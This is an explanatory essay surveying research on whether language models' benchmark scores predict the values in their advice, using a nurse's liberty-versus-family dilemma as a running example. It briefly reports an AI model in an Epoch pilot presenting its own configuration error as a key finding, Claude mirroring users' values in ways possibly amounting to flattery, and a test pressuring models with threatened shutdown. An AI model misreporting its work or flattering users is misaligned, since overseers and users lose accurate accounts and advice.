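# Whether a language model's benchmark scores predict the values in its advice

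## What the question asks and how its two halves are measured

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train them further to work as assistants. Developers, buyers and researchers compare the models using benchmarks, which are fixed tests of knowledge, reasoning or practical tasks with an agreed standard for marking the answers. People also ask the models questions that no such standard covers, such as what to do about a job or a sick relative.

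A 34-year-old nurse is offered a better-paid job abroad, but her father has begun to need help at home and both parents want her to stay. She asks a model whether to accept. One answer sets out the visa terms, the salary after tax and the price of home care, and advises her to go because it is her life and she can pay for help and fly back. Another answer gets the same facts right and is just as carefully reasoned, but advises her to decline because the family as a whole would lose more than she would gain. Nobody could mark either answer wrong. They differ in how they weigh liberty against collective welfare, meaning a person's freedom to choose against the good of a family, group or society.

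The nurse who picks the top-ranked model has probably picked a well-informed adviser. No published study appears to have directly measured whether the ranking also predicts which values the model's advice will favor. The evidence comes from studies of either benchmark scores or advice, including an audit of models' advice in ten countries, and from studies that relate capability to other kinds of values.

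### Benchmark scores, Arena ratings and the capability score

A benchmark score is a model's result on one fixed test, usually the percentage of questions it gets right. A developer's decisions about what the model should answer can affect this score, even though people read it as a measure of what the model can answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model whose safeguards made it refuse some questions. The model refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many academic disciplines, and still scored 53%, the highest result recorded up to then. Its standing dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures.

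On LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a user puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the answer they prefer, and the site turns the votes into ratings using the Elo system from chess (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests. Voters may prefer an answer because it is correct, but also because they agree with it. To the extent that they vote on agreement, the ratings already reflect their values, and correlating the ratings with the values in models' advice partly correlates values with values. The ratings still follow capability to a fair degree. *Safetywashing*, the 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.62 between Arena ratings and capability, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. The average correlation between one capability test and another was 0.68.

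Most models are run on many tests, and researchers often want to summarize the results in a single capability score. They usually compute it with principal component analysis, which starts from a table with models in the rows and tests in the columns. Ren and colleagues used this method to score 26 chat models from twelve benchmarks, as a step toward their finding that many tests of AI safety largely track capability.

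1. Rescale each column so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, is 1. Otherwise a test with widely spread marks would count for more than the rest.
2. Find one weight for each test, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, such that the weighted sum of a model's rescaled marks varies as much as possible from model to model.
3. Work out that weighted sum for each model. With rescaled marks z and weights w, the capability score is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … and so on through all the tests.

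A made-up case with three models and two tests is small enough to check by hand. With only two tests whose scores rise together, the weights are always equal, at 0.71 each.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 1, rescaled | Test 2, rescaled | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | −1.22 | −1.41 | −1.87 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| C | 80% | 40% | 1.22 | 0.71 | 1.37 |

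The single score captures 93% of the variation in the two rescaled columns. The lost 7% is mainly the fact that B is relatively better at test 2 and C at test 1. A score of zero is the average for the models in the table. Ren and colleagues' scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct to −7.56 for the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, and both figures would change if other models were added.

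The single number summarises real tables of benchmark scores fairly well. It captured 71% of the variation among Ren and colleagues' chat models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% across twelve newer benchmarks and 96 model configurations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which used the related method of factor analysis, attributes 75% to one factor across 156 models. The share may be falling. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% for those from September 2024 on, when developers began to release models specialised in reasoning. The later group contains only four models, so this is weak evidence of a decline.

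*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that principal component analysis treats all variation as real signal, including measurement error, while factor models set some aside as error. Principal component analysis also needs a score for every model on every test, so researchers have to fill in any that are missing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, avoids this problem by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together, so that models that took different tests can be placed on one scale.

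Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index with a margin of error. It puts OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, so the models' order is less certain than a leaderboard would suggest. Models close together on the index can also have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

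### Why the tests have to keep changing

A test can only rank models that get different scores on it. Krakauer measures this spread by the standard deviation of scores among models of about the same date. As the best models near the test's ceiling, the spread shrinks towards zero and the test stops separating them. The remaining differences may then be little more than noise, which can't correlate stably with anything. Zhu cites a 2026 finding by Akhtar and colleagues that nearly half of sixty benchmarks had reached this state, and that older ones were more likely to have done so.

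Humanity's Last Exam shows how quickly a test's ability to separate models can change. When Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026. Fable 5.2 used tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the 2025 models would be far behind even after allowing for that. In early 2025 the exam was too hard to separate most models, since nearly all of them scored near the bottom. It now separates them well, but in a year or so it may be too easy. A study that relates scores to values therefore has to choose tests on which its own models' scores still spread out, and a famous older test may be a poor choice.

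Another question is how well a good score predicts performance outside the test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and marked the results against the standard Epoch applies to its staff. The models did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which caused 22% of the runs to return no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models under test.

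A second round followed in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the staff standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. Competence at office work is much closer to what benchmarks measure than values are. If models with similar index scores can differ by 17 points at office work, we should not assume without checking that those scores carry information about values.

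### Values that show in an answer

The other half of the question is about values, which have to be measured without access to what happens inside a model. An expressed value is a consideration, about what matters or what someone ought to do, that visibly shapes a model's answer. The first answer to the nurse expresses personal autonomy and the other expresses family obligation, whether or not the model itself has values.

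This definition follows *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of its own models. The team drew 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week of February 2025, about nine in ten of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model filtered out the mainly factual ones, leaving 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values in each answer, based on what the answer endorsed or introduced and how it framed the choices. This produced 3,307 different values. Human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with the labels 98.8% of the time.

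Most of what turned up has little to do with moral conflict. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and professionalism in 22.9%, while three quarters of the values on the list each appeared in fewer than one conversation in 2,500. "Filial piety" is one of these rare values. Autonomy appears in several forms, as a personal right, a patient's autonomy, or a team's independence at work. A count over ordinary conversations would be too coarse to answer the nurse's question, because liberty and family duty rarely conflict in them. A researcher would have to write such dilemmas and put them to the models.

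Every model would also have to be given the same dilemma in the same words. Huang and colleagues found that Claude often mirrors the values a user brings. If a nurse writes that family means everything to her, for example, its advice may emphasize family too. *Values in the wild*, Anthropic's shorter account of the study, reports that Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28.2% of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%, and notes that the data can't separate appropriate mirroring from flattery.

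The study also doesn't compare developers, so it can't show whether values vary with capability. A check with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave very similar results. That would fit the idea that the developer matters more than the model's generation, but the check stays within one model family (a set of models that share data, methods or a base model) and covers values in general.

Labelling is a further difficulty, because Claude labelled Claude's answers, and Anthropic concedes that this may have tilted the results towards the company's own principles. The reviewers' high agreement helps, but checking a proposed label is easier than choosing one from scratch. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares the scores that seven language models gave to the same texts on several qualities. Shared differences in the models' scores explained 85% of the variation for sentiment, meaning how positive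 or negative a text is, but only 60% on average. How far an answer favours liberty seems more likely to resemble the qualities on which the models agreed less, so a study should use more than one labelling model, and people as well.

The source of a model's expressed values is disputed, but one plausible source is post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, which shapes how it behaves as an assistant. Anthropic describes its post-training as choosing preferred behaviours and training Claude to produce answers that fit them, but says it can't be certain Claude will keep to them.

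### Liberty against welfare, and three contrasts close to it

Studies of models' values often use scales that seem to measure the trade-off between liberty and collective welfare but measure something else. One such scale, from cross-cultural research, runs from individualism, which puts personal choice first, to collectivism, which puts group obligations first. It describes the general outlook of a person or a whole country, whereas the trade-off between liberty and welfare arises in a particular decision. Someone with a collectivist outlook can still favor liberty in a given case. For example, a woman who feels strong duties to her own parents may still think that her sister should be free to ignore them.

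Libertarian and authoritarian politics differ over how much power the state should have over people. The nurse may need a visa, but her dilemma is about what she owes her parents. A model could oppose nearly every law that restricts personal conduct and still tell her to stay home, on the ground that free people have obligations too. A political questionnaire would classify that model as libertarian, even though its advice would put family duty above personal freedom.

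Efficiency against equality is a conflict over how a group shares its costs and benefits. Suppose the nurse stays and has two brothers. The family loses the least in wages if the lowest earner does all the caring, while an equal rota loses more but spreads the burden. Both plans serve the family's welfare, and neither has much to do with anyone's freedom to leave. A finding that stronger models prefer larger totals to equal shares would therefore not show how they weigh the family's welfare against the nurse's freedom to leave.

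Answers on the neighbouring scales may well correlate with advice about liberty and welfare, but until someone tests this, results on those scales are indirect evidence.

### Correlation, prediction and cause

A correlation coefficient, r, can relate each model's capability score to a measure of its advice, such as the percentage of 200 dilemmas in which it tells people to follow their own wishes. It runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures follow a straight line across models. With both measures rescaled as before, r is the average of the products of each model's two values. For the two tests in the small table above, that is (1.73 + 0 + 0.87) / 3, or 0.87. In the planned comparison, an r near 1 would mean that higher-scoring models side more with personal freedom, and an r near −1 would mean that they side more with the group.

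An r near 0 rules out only a straight-line relation, so middling models could still differ from both weak and strong ones. Also, r doesn't measure how large a difference is. If the weakest model sides with freedom in 50% of the dilemmas, the strongest in 52%, and the rest fall on a straight line between them, r is 1 even though no user would notice the difference.

A benchmark score predicts the values in a model's advice if knowing the score helps someone guess that advice more accurately. Showing that capability causes those values is harder, because the advice would have to change when capability rises and everything else stays the same. Krakauer borrows a warning from research on human intelligence that a general index can summarise a system without causing anything in it.

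The main obstacle is confounding, in which a third factor affects both capability and values and can create a correlation between them. Release date is a strong candidate. It accounts for half of the variation in the main capability factor in Zhu's data, and newer models also have newer training data and post-training. If developers had all moved their models towards respect for personal choice over the past two years, perhaps for commercial reasons, capability would predict the change without having caused it.

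A link between scores and values could also come from the developer. If one company had five strong models that favour autonomy and another had five weaker ones that favour family duty, a plot of the ten would show a steep line. But the line would reflect only two companies' choices, because models from one family aren't independent observations. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Zhu's larger table has 421 rows, but one model can fill several of them at different reasoning settings.

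A correlation without a causal link might be good enough for the nurse, as long as it held. But it could easily break, because a developer could change the advice in the next round of post-training without changing the score.

There are three competing explanations for such a correlation. The first is that values change with capability, so that better knowledge and reasoning shift the weight a model gives to liberty or welfare, whoever built it. The second is that training data and developers' choices set the values, and scores predict them only to the extent that strong models happen to come from the same developer or period. The third, sceptical explanation is that the apparent relation comes from the tests. Stronger models may, for example, answer forced-choice questions (which make a model pick one of a few fixed options) more consistently without giving the nurse any different advice.

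## The view that values change as models become more capable

A model's advice could change as it becomes more capable, even if no developer intended it. Whether the nurse should take the job abroad depends partly on how fast her father is likely to get worse, whether other relatives live nearby and whether her old job would still be there in two years. A weak model may miss most of this and give stock advice about living your own life or honouring your parents. A stronger model works out more of how each choice would affect each person, and those details sometimes change its advice. For example, if paid carers could cover nearly everything her father needs, the family would lose little if she left.

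Better reasoning may also make advice more consistent. A weak model might tell the nurse to go but tell a man in the same position to stay. A model that can follow the principle behind its own advice is more likely to treat the two alike. Larger models also learn their training text more thoroughly, and developers train them on much of the same text, so the strongest models may share more of the judgements that people express in it.

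People who defend this view tend to fail to distinguish three claims that need separate evidence. The coherence claim is that a more capable model's preferences are more consistent with each other. The similarity claim is that more capable models have more similar preferences. The direction claim is that preferences shift towards particular values, such as liberty or collective welfare, as capability rises.

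Each of these claims could be true without the others. A model that always sides with the individual is as coherent as one that always sides with the family. Ten strong models could agree closely with each other and still, on average, side with the individual as often as ten weak ones. Only the direction claim predicts that higher-scoring models will lean further towards the nurse's freedom, or towards her parents, than lower-scoring ones.

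### Coherence in *Utility Engineering*

The best-known evidence concerns the coherence of models' preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from "You receive a pet parrot" to "AIs gain the legal right to own property". In each prompt, the team gave a model two descriptions, asked which outcome it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, because the order of the options can affect the choice. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, so the team used a program that selected the most informative pairs as it ran, about 9,000 by default. Here, a model "prefers" an outcome if it picks it more often than the alternative, which implies nothing about wants or feelings.

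A model's preferences are coherent if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, given any two outcomes, the model either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. When both hold, all the outcomes can be ranked on a single scale, and economists call the numbers on that scale utilities.

Real choices waver, so the team fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance of picking x over y is then

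P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Let the discovery of a new particle have μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.6, a gift of $5,000 have μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8, and a coffee mug have μ = −0.5 and σ = 0.6. For the particle against the money, the means differ by 0.5 and the square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should pick the particle Φ(0.5) of the time, or 69%. It should pick the money over the mug 84% of the time and the particle over the mug 96% of the time. The researchers could check these predictions against pairs they had left out of the fitting. If a model mostly chose the mug over the particle, its preferences would be circular, and no values of μ could reproduce all three results.

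Fitted utilities predicted the held-out choices better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many academic subjects. The correlation was 0.756. For GPT-4o the predictions were right 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Stronger models also chose more decisively, and their preferences ran in circles less often. The chance of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models, whereas coin-flip preferences would produce one a quarter of the time. (In the later conference version Mazeika and colleagues give GPT-4o a log probability of −1.61 for a cycle. That is about 2.5% if the logarithm is to base 10, so the 1% figure may not cover every leading model.)

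The team also offered the models lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100. A coherent chooser values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap between this average and the value the models placed on the lottery shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.874.

These results support only the coherence claim. A model that consistently ranked the coffee mug above everything else could pass every test.

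### How well the coherence claim has held up

One objection is that a forced choice can produce a preference where there would otherwise be none. *Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave GPT-4o the same kind of comparison for 11 countries. It again ranked the countries when the four-point scale had no middle option, but when they added a fifth option for "no preference", it chose that option in 100% of the comparisons. The test covered only one model and one topic, where equal treatment is the obvious answer, and it is more relevant to what the values are than to whether coherence rises with capability. But it matters for advice, because a model talking to the nurse can say that both choices are reasonable.

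Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenge the coherence claim most directly in *Incoherent Values?*. They took statements from the original set, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. In a made-up example, the versions would range from a right to choose between two local schools to a right to choose any school in the country. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose a more attractive version at least as often as a less attractive one when each is compared with the same unrelated statement.

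Across 16 model set-ups and 100 of these ladders, only 59.5% of the win-rate curves passed. Larger models didn't reliably do better, and the three GPT-5.4 models are an example.

| GPT-5.4 model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%, slightly above the largest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning on. Reasoning before answering made more difference than model size. The coherence claim could still be partly right, since reasoning also raises benchmark scores and is arguably part of capability.

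Most curves rose overall, but a curve fails the test if it has even one small dip among its seven points. A completely flat curve passes, so a model can score well even if it doesn't respond to the differences between versions. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, and its curves were notably flat.

The breakdown by topic matters more than the average for the nurse's question. Personal freedom was the least coherent of the 12 categories, at 38% with reasoning off and 39% with it on. The category on life and species rose from 68% to 89% with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreement about freedom and religion in their training text. If so, general coherence is a poor guide to coherence on personal freedom, which more reasoning may not improve much.

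Other tests have given this view more support. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten providers carry out whichever task they chose. The more capable models again had stronger and less circular preferences. The models ranged from 12 to 57 on a general capability index, a far wider gap than that between the GPT-5.4 models. Coherence probably rises between very weak and fairly strong models, partly because the weakest answer almost at random, but whether it keeps rising among the strong ones is much less clear.

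Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average across seven recent models, leaving little room for improvement on the original measure. Individual models averaged between 93.4% and 95.6%. Having a coherent ranking also had no visible effect on the models' work. When the researchers promised to fund an outcome in return for a winning essay or translation, blind judges preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

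Models can also give inconsistent answers when asked for numbers instead of choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how much a person would pay for various items, and no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so this is only weak evidence against the claim about a model's own choices.

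### Whether capable models agree with one another

To test the similarity claim, Mazeika and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between every pair of models' lists of 500 utilities. This is 1 when two lists are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exact opposites. Across 21 models, similarity rose markedly as both models' MMLU scores increased. Stronger models' utilities also differed less than weaker models' did from those of the four models nearest in score.

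This is good evidence that capable models of that period ranked these outcomes similarly. But the seven highest-scoring models in the grid came from three developers, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, so they count as fewer than seven independent cases. Noise in the weak models' answers would also lower their similarity to every other model.

*AI Revealed Preferences* partially addresses the worry about noise. Two models' rankings typically correlated at about 0.79 for question types and about 0.5 to 0.6 for work tasks. On the work tasks, Wang and colleagues found that strong models tended to agree with each other, as did weak models. Pure noise would not make weak models agree, so something systematic seems to differ between the two groups. However, these preferences were about which jobs to take on, and preferring technical work to real estate does not imply any particular view of family duty.

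Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the convergence comes from pre-training on overlapping data. In that case, capability would mostly indicate how fully a model had absorbed the shared text. Later training can undo the similarity. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, the model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its position on US policy moved away from the tight cluster that most models formed.

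### Duty and outcomes in trolley problems

There is less evidence about which way values change. The closest test of a trade-off between principles and total welfare uses trolley problems, in which someone has to decide who lives and who dies. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) presents 640 cases about a self-driving car with failed brakes. The cases vary in the age, sex, fitness and social status of the people in two groups, and in the size of each group, from one to five. Models had to explain their reasoning and then choose whom to save.

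Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types. Some were outcome-based (consequentialist), such as saving the most lives or saving the people with the longest left to live. Others were duty-based (deontological), such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. Each model then received a score from −1, if all its reasons were duty-based, to +1, if all were outcome-based. Reasons that Gemini ranked first counted more toward the score.

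The researchers measured capability by MMLU scores from a public leaderboard. Across all cases, the correlation between capability and type of reasoning was −0.233, which was not statistically significant (the reported p-value of 0.2156 implies about 30 models). The correlation depended on group size. It was −0.629 when the groups were equal, with stronger models giving more duty-based reasons, but +0.426 when one group was larger, with stronger models giving more outcome-based reasons.

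A better reasoner would plausibly respond more to whatever separates the two options. If five people are on one side and one is on the other, the numbers are an obvious reason to choose. If there is one person on each side, the numbers don't favor either option, and an appeal to equal treatment is more natural. The stronger models moved in both directions, depending on the case, and the average hid most of this movement. Similarly, a stronger model might side with the nurse more often when her parents have good alternatives and less often when they have none, and a single percentage over all dilemmas might not change.

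The shift towards welfare is clearer when six reasoning models are compared with their closest non-reasoning counterparts. All six reasoning models saved the larger group more often, and five of them also gave more outcome-based reasons. QwQ 32B, for example, saved the larger group in 93% of the cases where the groups differed in size, compared with 77% for Qwen 2.5 32B.

The measure depends on how the question is put, with an average score of 0.052 when models reasoned first and 0.230 when they chose first and explained afterwards. More importantly, nobody's liberty is at stake in these cases. The people in the road have no choice to make about their own lives, so a preference for saving five over one doesn't show whether a model would advise the nurse to give up a job for her parents' sake.

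### Model size and political answers

Political tests seem to show a clearer trend, with larger models leaning further left. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that matches voters with parties. They turned each model's agreement with five parties into seats in an imaginary parliament and averaged the seats' positions on a left-right scale. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 9% left of centre, compared with 14% for models with 32 billion and 22% for larger ones.

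Seven models is a very small sample, and the only ones named above 32 billion parameters are two Llama models from Meta, so the trend at the largest sizes may reflect one developer. Release date also had an effect, as the Llama 3 models were about 3 percentage points further left than the Llama 2 models of similar size. Parameter count is also only a rough measure of capability, because a recent small model can outscore an old large one.

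Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a far more careful design in a later study, *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They gave the Political Compass questionnaire to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and other settings, in 14 languages. On average, most of the models leaned towards the libertarian left, but some of the smallest were near the centre. Debevc and colleagues warn against calling those small models moderate. Random answers average to exactly the centre in their design, so a model that answers with hardly any consistency looks the same as a centrist.

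Larger models do not always lean further left when they summarise news. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports that, given equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning articles, larger Gemma 3 models wrote more right-leaning summaries than the smallest one did. Smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left, while the largest leaned centre-right. Summarising an article and advising a nurse both differ from answering a questionnaire.

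Capable models don't all have the same political lean. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models using role-play over several turns and scored them on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged −7.81, and its scores varied much more between scenarios.

### The convergence hypothesis

The strongest version of the view is that models that reason well enough will arrive at the same values regardless of their training. The argument is that a capable reasoner can see a situation from the perspective of everyone affected, and that anyone who does this will recognise others' interests as reasons to act. Knowing a lot about ethics would then matter less than being able to set aside the viewpoint of an assigned role.

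An independent experimenter tried to illustrate this view with a fictional case in which models advised a mining company on whether to use an intelligent alien species as unpaid labour. The prompt presented the plan as a business proposal, ruled out legal trouble and instructed the models to reason from first principles, without appeal to existing consensus. In a second round, the experimenter also told the models that they would be shut down and replaced if they did not recommend the plan. A trial counted as "converged" when the model rejected the plan because of the species' interests.

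| Model | Capability tier (1 is highest) | Converged, no threat | Converged, with threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 2 | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 2 | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1 | 0 (refused all 20) | 0 (refused all 20) |

In one trial, Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified the aliens' interests and then treated them as something for the company to exploit. The experimenter takes this as a sign that weaker models keep to the viewpoint of their assigned role.

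The rates rise from the weakest model to the middle ones, but the experiment provides little evidence. It had five models, three of them from Meta, and the only top-tier model refused every trial, which left the hypothesis untested at the top tier, where it matters most. Even the largest gap without the threat, 10 against 16 out of 20, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models had the same underlying rate. One person classified all the answers, which is a serious problem because most of the apparent trend comes from borderline cases. Without the threat, the four models that answered had 2, 1, 2 and 2 clear failures to converge, which shows no trend, while the number of trials marked "ambiguous" fell from 8 to 2. People have also written a great deal against slavery, and telling a model to ignore consensus doesn't remove that writing from its training.

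If the hypothesis is right and capable models converge, their values should be less spread out than those of weak models. A more careful study could test this, but an ordinary correlation between capability and advice can miss it entirely. Suppose three weak models, each scored 0 for capability, give advice that favors personal freedom in 20%, 50% and 80% of dilemmas, and three strong models, each scored 1, do so in 48%, 50% and 52%. Both groups average 50%, so the correlation is 0, even though the standard deviation is 24.5 percentage points among the weak models and 1.6 among the strong ones. The correlation between capability and each model's distance from the average does show the difference, at −0.68.

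Some data show this kind of narrowing. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model set-ups on self-driving car dilemmas that people around the world had already answered. Takemoto measured how strongly nine factors, such as age or obeying the law, affected each model's choices, then calculated the distance between this profile and the human average. Larger models tended to be closer to the human average, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between size and distance, and the pattern held after adjustment for model family. The distance fell by about 21% with each tenfold increase in size. Two models at a distance d from the same point can be at most 2d apart, so the largest possible difference between models shrinks as they get closer to the human average.

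Takemoto also saw less scatter among the larger models, though only from looking at the plot. Takemoto suggests that the models may be approaching a shared moral profile, or that each may be getting more consistent. These explanations have different implications for advice, because models that are each consistent can still disagree with one another.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and reports that large closed models cluster around one profile, high in stimulation and self-direction, while smaller open models are scattered. The paper's table supports this less clearly. Nine of the 12 closed models it lists are closest to that profile, but six of those nine are from OpenAI, including the old GPT-3.5 Turbo. The closed models' distances from the human average also cover a wider range than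 the open models'.

Self-direction, which covers independent thought and choice, is the value in that study closest to personal liberty. It ranks among the top three values for 7 of the 12 closed models and 5 of the 10 open ones, so a high ranking is only slightly more common among the closed models.

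## The view that training data and developers' choices set the values

Suppose two companies build assistants from the same base model, which was trained only to predict text. One company trains it on example answers that mostly tell people to follow their own plans, and the other uses answers that mostly remind people of their duties. Both assistants would have the same information about visa rules and care costs and would probably get similar benchmark scores, but they could give the nurse opposite advice.

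People who hold this view think that most differences between models' values come from training data and developers' choices. If the leading developers all favoured personal freedom this year, the advice from high-scoring models would favour it too, but the link between scores and that value would weaken once a company with other priorities caught up on benchmarks.

Training data and developers' choices are separate influences, though. A company may pick example answers because they are clear and helpful, without noticing that most of them favor the same view of family duty.

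### How training can change values but not scores

Values can first enter a model in pre-training, when it learns to predict text. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), writing about OpenAI's early model GPT-3, point out that a model picks up the values in the text along with the words. Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, is an extreme case. In tests by The Economist, which Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes, Talkie rated God as extremely important and put more weight on law and order than any leading model did. But Talkie would also do badly on most current benchmarks because it has read nothing written after 1930, so it isn't a clean test of the view.

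In supervised fine-tuning, which comes next, the developer collects example questions with good answers and adjusts the model to make those answers as probable as possible. Suppose 100 of the examples are about people in the nurse's position, and 70 of them advise leaving. If the model advises leaving with probability q, the probability of that set of answers is q⁷⁰(1 − q)³⁰, which is highest when q is 0.7. If only 30 advised leaving, the probability would be highest when q is 0.3. Neither set contains anything about chemistry, so neither directly trains the model's answers to chemistry questions. Those answers may still change, because the same parameters produce all the answers, and only experiments can show by how much.

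Many developers then use preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), developers train a second model to predict which answers people like, then reward the first model for answers that the second rates highly. If both answers in a pair tell the nurse to go and the better one is only clearer, training on that pair makes the model's answers clearer but has little effect on its values.

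Both methods also keep the model close to its starting point. If either method solved its training problem exactly, a given difference in reward would multiply the starting odds of one answer against another by a fixed amount. If the reward multiplies the odds of "stay" by 9, a model that started with a 50% chance of answering "stay" ends at 90%, but a model that started at 5% reaches only 32%. Values from an early stage of training can therefore survive a later stage that pushes against them.

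### Experiments that change only the data

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how far the opinions in training data carry over into the model. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They used these questions to build 11 training sets, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained three base models on each set.

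The agreement score is the number of a model's answers that match one group's majority, divided by the number that match either group's. After supervised fine-tuning on the party questions, Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the mix. The mix barely affected scores on general benchmarks. The table gives results for MMLU and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

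| Base model | MMLU before | MMLU after (mean of 11 mixes) | Standard deviation across mixes | GSM8K before | GSM8K after (mean of 11 mixes) | Standard deviation across mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8% | 61.7% | 1.4 | 49.7% | 39.8% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.4% | 77.1% | 0.5 | 83.0% | 83.4% | 0.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.5% | 61.8% | 0.8 | 68.8% | 65.5% | 0.6 |

The training itself lowered some benchmark scores, especially Llama's. But Liu and colleagues found no consistent relation between scores on eight benchmarks and the mix of opinions, so someone who knew only a model's MMLU score would have had little chance of guessing whose opinions it gave.

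The swing from 0.00 to 0.99 exaggerates how much the models had learned about politics, because it comes from questions they had already seen in different wording. In a later part of the study, the gap between Llama models with opposite leanings averaged 63 percentage points on such questions and 29 on questions that the training had not covered. More worryingly, when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the mix usually reversed too. This suggests that the models had partly learned a habit of picking high or low option numbers rather than a value.

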